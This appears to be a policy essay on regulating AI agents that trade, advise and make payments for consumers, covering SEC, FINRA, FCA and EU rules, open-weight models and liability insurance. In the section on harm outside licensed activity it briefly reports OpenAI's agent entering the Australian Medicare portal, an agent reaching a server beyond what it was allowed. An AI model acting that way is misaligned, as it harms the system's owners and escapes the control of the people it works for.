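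In the EU, a broker might have to treat such orders as its own algorithmic trading, because ESMA requires this of the firm that executes another market participant's algorithmic order. ESMA seems to have had professional firms in mind, though, and its briefing doesn't discuss small investors' agents.

It is harder to say who must consider whether a trade suits the customer. A US broker that recommends a stock must act in the customer's best interest, but if the customer's own agent chooses the stock, the broker has made no recommendation. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the US law firm Debevoise, notes that an agentic tool that provides investment advice could trigger the duty to register as an investment adviser. Registered advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty.

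It is unclear who would have to register as an investment adviser. The AI developer sold a general assistant, the customer wrote the instructions, and the broker provided the connection. US law exempts publishers of impersonal advice, such as investment newsletters, but advice is hard to call impersonal if the agent knows the customer's income and debts. For now, an agent can put someone's savings into a few risky shares without any licensed person considering whether that is wise.

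### What US regulators have told firms

House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) put these questions to the SEC in a letter of 23 June. They pointed out that brokers disclaim any control, supervision, monitoring or audit of customers' agents in their disclosures. Their 13 questions include what liability AI developers bear, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and when an agent's developer must register. They asked for answers by 31 July. As of 13 August, the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

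The letter also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in June 2025, along with its plan to extend Regulation SCI.

FINRA has dealt mostly with brokers' use of their own agents. Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* in early 2026 that firms were beginning to explore several kinds of agents, including ones that devise strategies and execute trades. He added that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral and that his observations created no new requirements.

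FINRA published its latest oversight report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The practices FINRA's report suggests for AI agents include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

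FINRA suggests that brokers keep agents out of their trading systems, while some of those brokers invite customers' agents to trade. These positions can be reconciled, because a customer's agent can reach one account and a broker's agent might reach thousands. But many customers' agents run on the same few models. Adoni counted ten major brokers and platforms that let AI models connect to accounts, and nine of them allow Anthropic's Claude. If 50,000 agents sold the same stock at once, every order could be lawful, and no broker would have broken a rule.

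In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff took a position similar to FINRA's. They reminded registered firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI, and created no new duties.

### When a technology company needs a licence

The UK has gone further in telling technology companies how financial regulation applies to them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without permission.

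Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime to carry on a regulated activity without authorisation, and customers can generally recover money they paid under the resulting agreements.

An agent may need authorisation even if it only gives advice and never moves money. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice and financial promotions, as well as payments and arranging credit, among the activities that may require authorisation. Stan's rule of thumb, which places the line where an agent stops providing information and starts acting, is therefore useful but too simple.

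Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that a product can also become a regulated service after its launch. Suppose an app lists the savings accounts with the best interest rates, and an update six months later lets it move the user's money to whichever pays most. The company may have started providing a payment service without launching a new product, so it needs to check the law before each major update. Trading firms similarly have to check whether a change is material, but the answer determines whether they must retest, not whether their business is legal.

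Banks and other licensed firms, along with their senior managers, stay responsible for the AI the firms use, whether they built it or bought it. Firms must understand how much autonomy a system has and be able to control it in real time and under stress. Albu reports that they also need to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what it may do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

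The FCA's consumer guidance describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. Limits are more practical for an agent that buys groceries every week, but they make disputes harder to resolve. If a customer allows purchases of up to £100 and the agent spends £95 on the wrong thing, it has made a mistake while acting within its authority. Breeden listed liability for erroneous transactions among the biggest questions for regulators and industry, and the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payments law should treat agents.

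### Do agents need duties of their own?

Aydin Bonabi, a regulatory lawyer who founded a company that sells compliance software, argues in *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance* (2026) that brokers can launch AI trading products under the existing rules. He says customers have used automated programs for decades, and AI only lets them write the instructions in English instead of code. He would ask a firm to show that it could reconstruct a disputed trade six months later, including the customer's instruction, the AI's interpretation and the final order.

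Bonabi's argument assumes that the client still makes the investment decision. That holds for a customer who tells an agent to sell 100 shares if the price drops below $50, but it is doubtful for one who accepts Robinhood's invitation to have an agent build a portfolio from scratch, because that customer has decided little beyond the amount to invest. Bonabi acknowledges that the legal analysis becomes more complex as a product moves from execution towards advice.

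The case for new rules starts from that second customer. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a conventional program, which executes a predetermined strategy, with an agent that changes its strategy and manages its own risk while people set only the overall objective. The person who set the objective may have been unable to foresee the order. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, most AI models lost money and made very different decisions when given the same instructions. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer he interviewed, expects responsibility to shift towards whoever had the capability and control to prevent the harm.

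Bonabi is right about agents that licensed firms use themselves. A new duty would add little there, because a broker already answers for its agent's order even if nobody at the broker understands how the agent chose it. But when a customer's own agent picks the investments, existing rules don't clearly give anyone a duty of care to the customer. The obvious candidate for that duty is the company that markets the agent as able to invest, and the FCA's position suggests the same. Making the broker responsible would be simpler to enforce, but the broker can't see the customer's conversations with the agent or test every model that might connect.

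### Agents with no licensed firm behind them

The principle is weakest where no licensed firm stands between an agent and the people it can harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, change little on a stock exchange because their orders still pass through a broker. But if somebody runs one on her own computer as a financial adviser, there may be no provider for the FCA to authorise. The developer can't withdraw or repair copies already downloaded. Holding developers liable for every later use would probably stop most of them from publishing models, while holding only the user liable leaves victims to pursue somebody who may be hard to find or have no money.

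On decentralised crypto exchanges, programs on a blockchain swap one token for another without a broker. An AI agent with its own digital wallet can trade there directly. The EU's main law on crypto markets does not cover fully decentralised services, so no firm has to check the order or take responsibility for it. Supervisors can act mainly where people exchange tokens for ordinary money.

**Harm outside licensed activity.** Most of what AI agents do needs no licence. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI held no licence that a regulator could revoke, and the agent did not go through a regulated company to reach the server.

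General law still applies in such cases. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, said that such products must have fair terms and must not mislead users (CMA (2026)). The four UK regulators that share responsibility for digital services had already said that existing law applies, in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). These rules protect the person who signs up for an agent, but do much less for a stranger whose server the agent breaks into.

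A new EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective program injures someone or damages their private property or data, they can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the fund's €980,000, or damage to data used only for work. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

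Victims who rely on general law have to identify the agent's owner and prove their case after the harm. A broker knows its client in advance, holds some of the client's money and can refuse the order. Requiring insurance for agents that do risky work could give victims some of the same protection. Car owners in most countries must insure against harm to others, so a victim can collect even if the driver has no money. But an insurer can't set a sensible price without knowing how often agents cause damage, and companies don't yet have to report most of those incidents.
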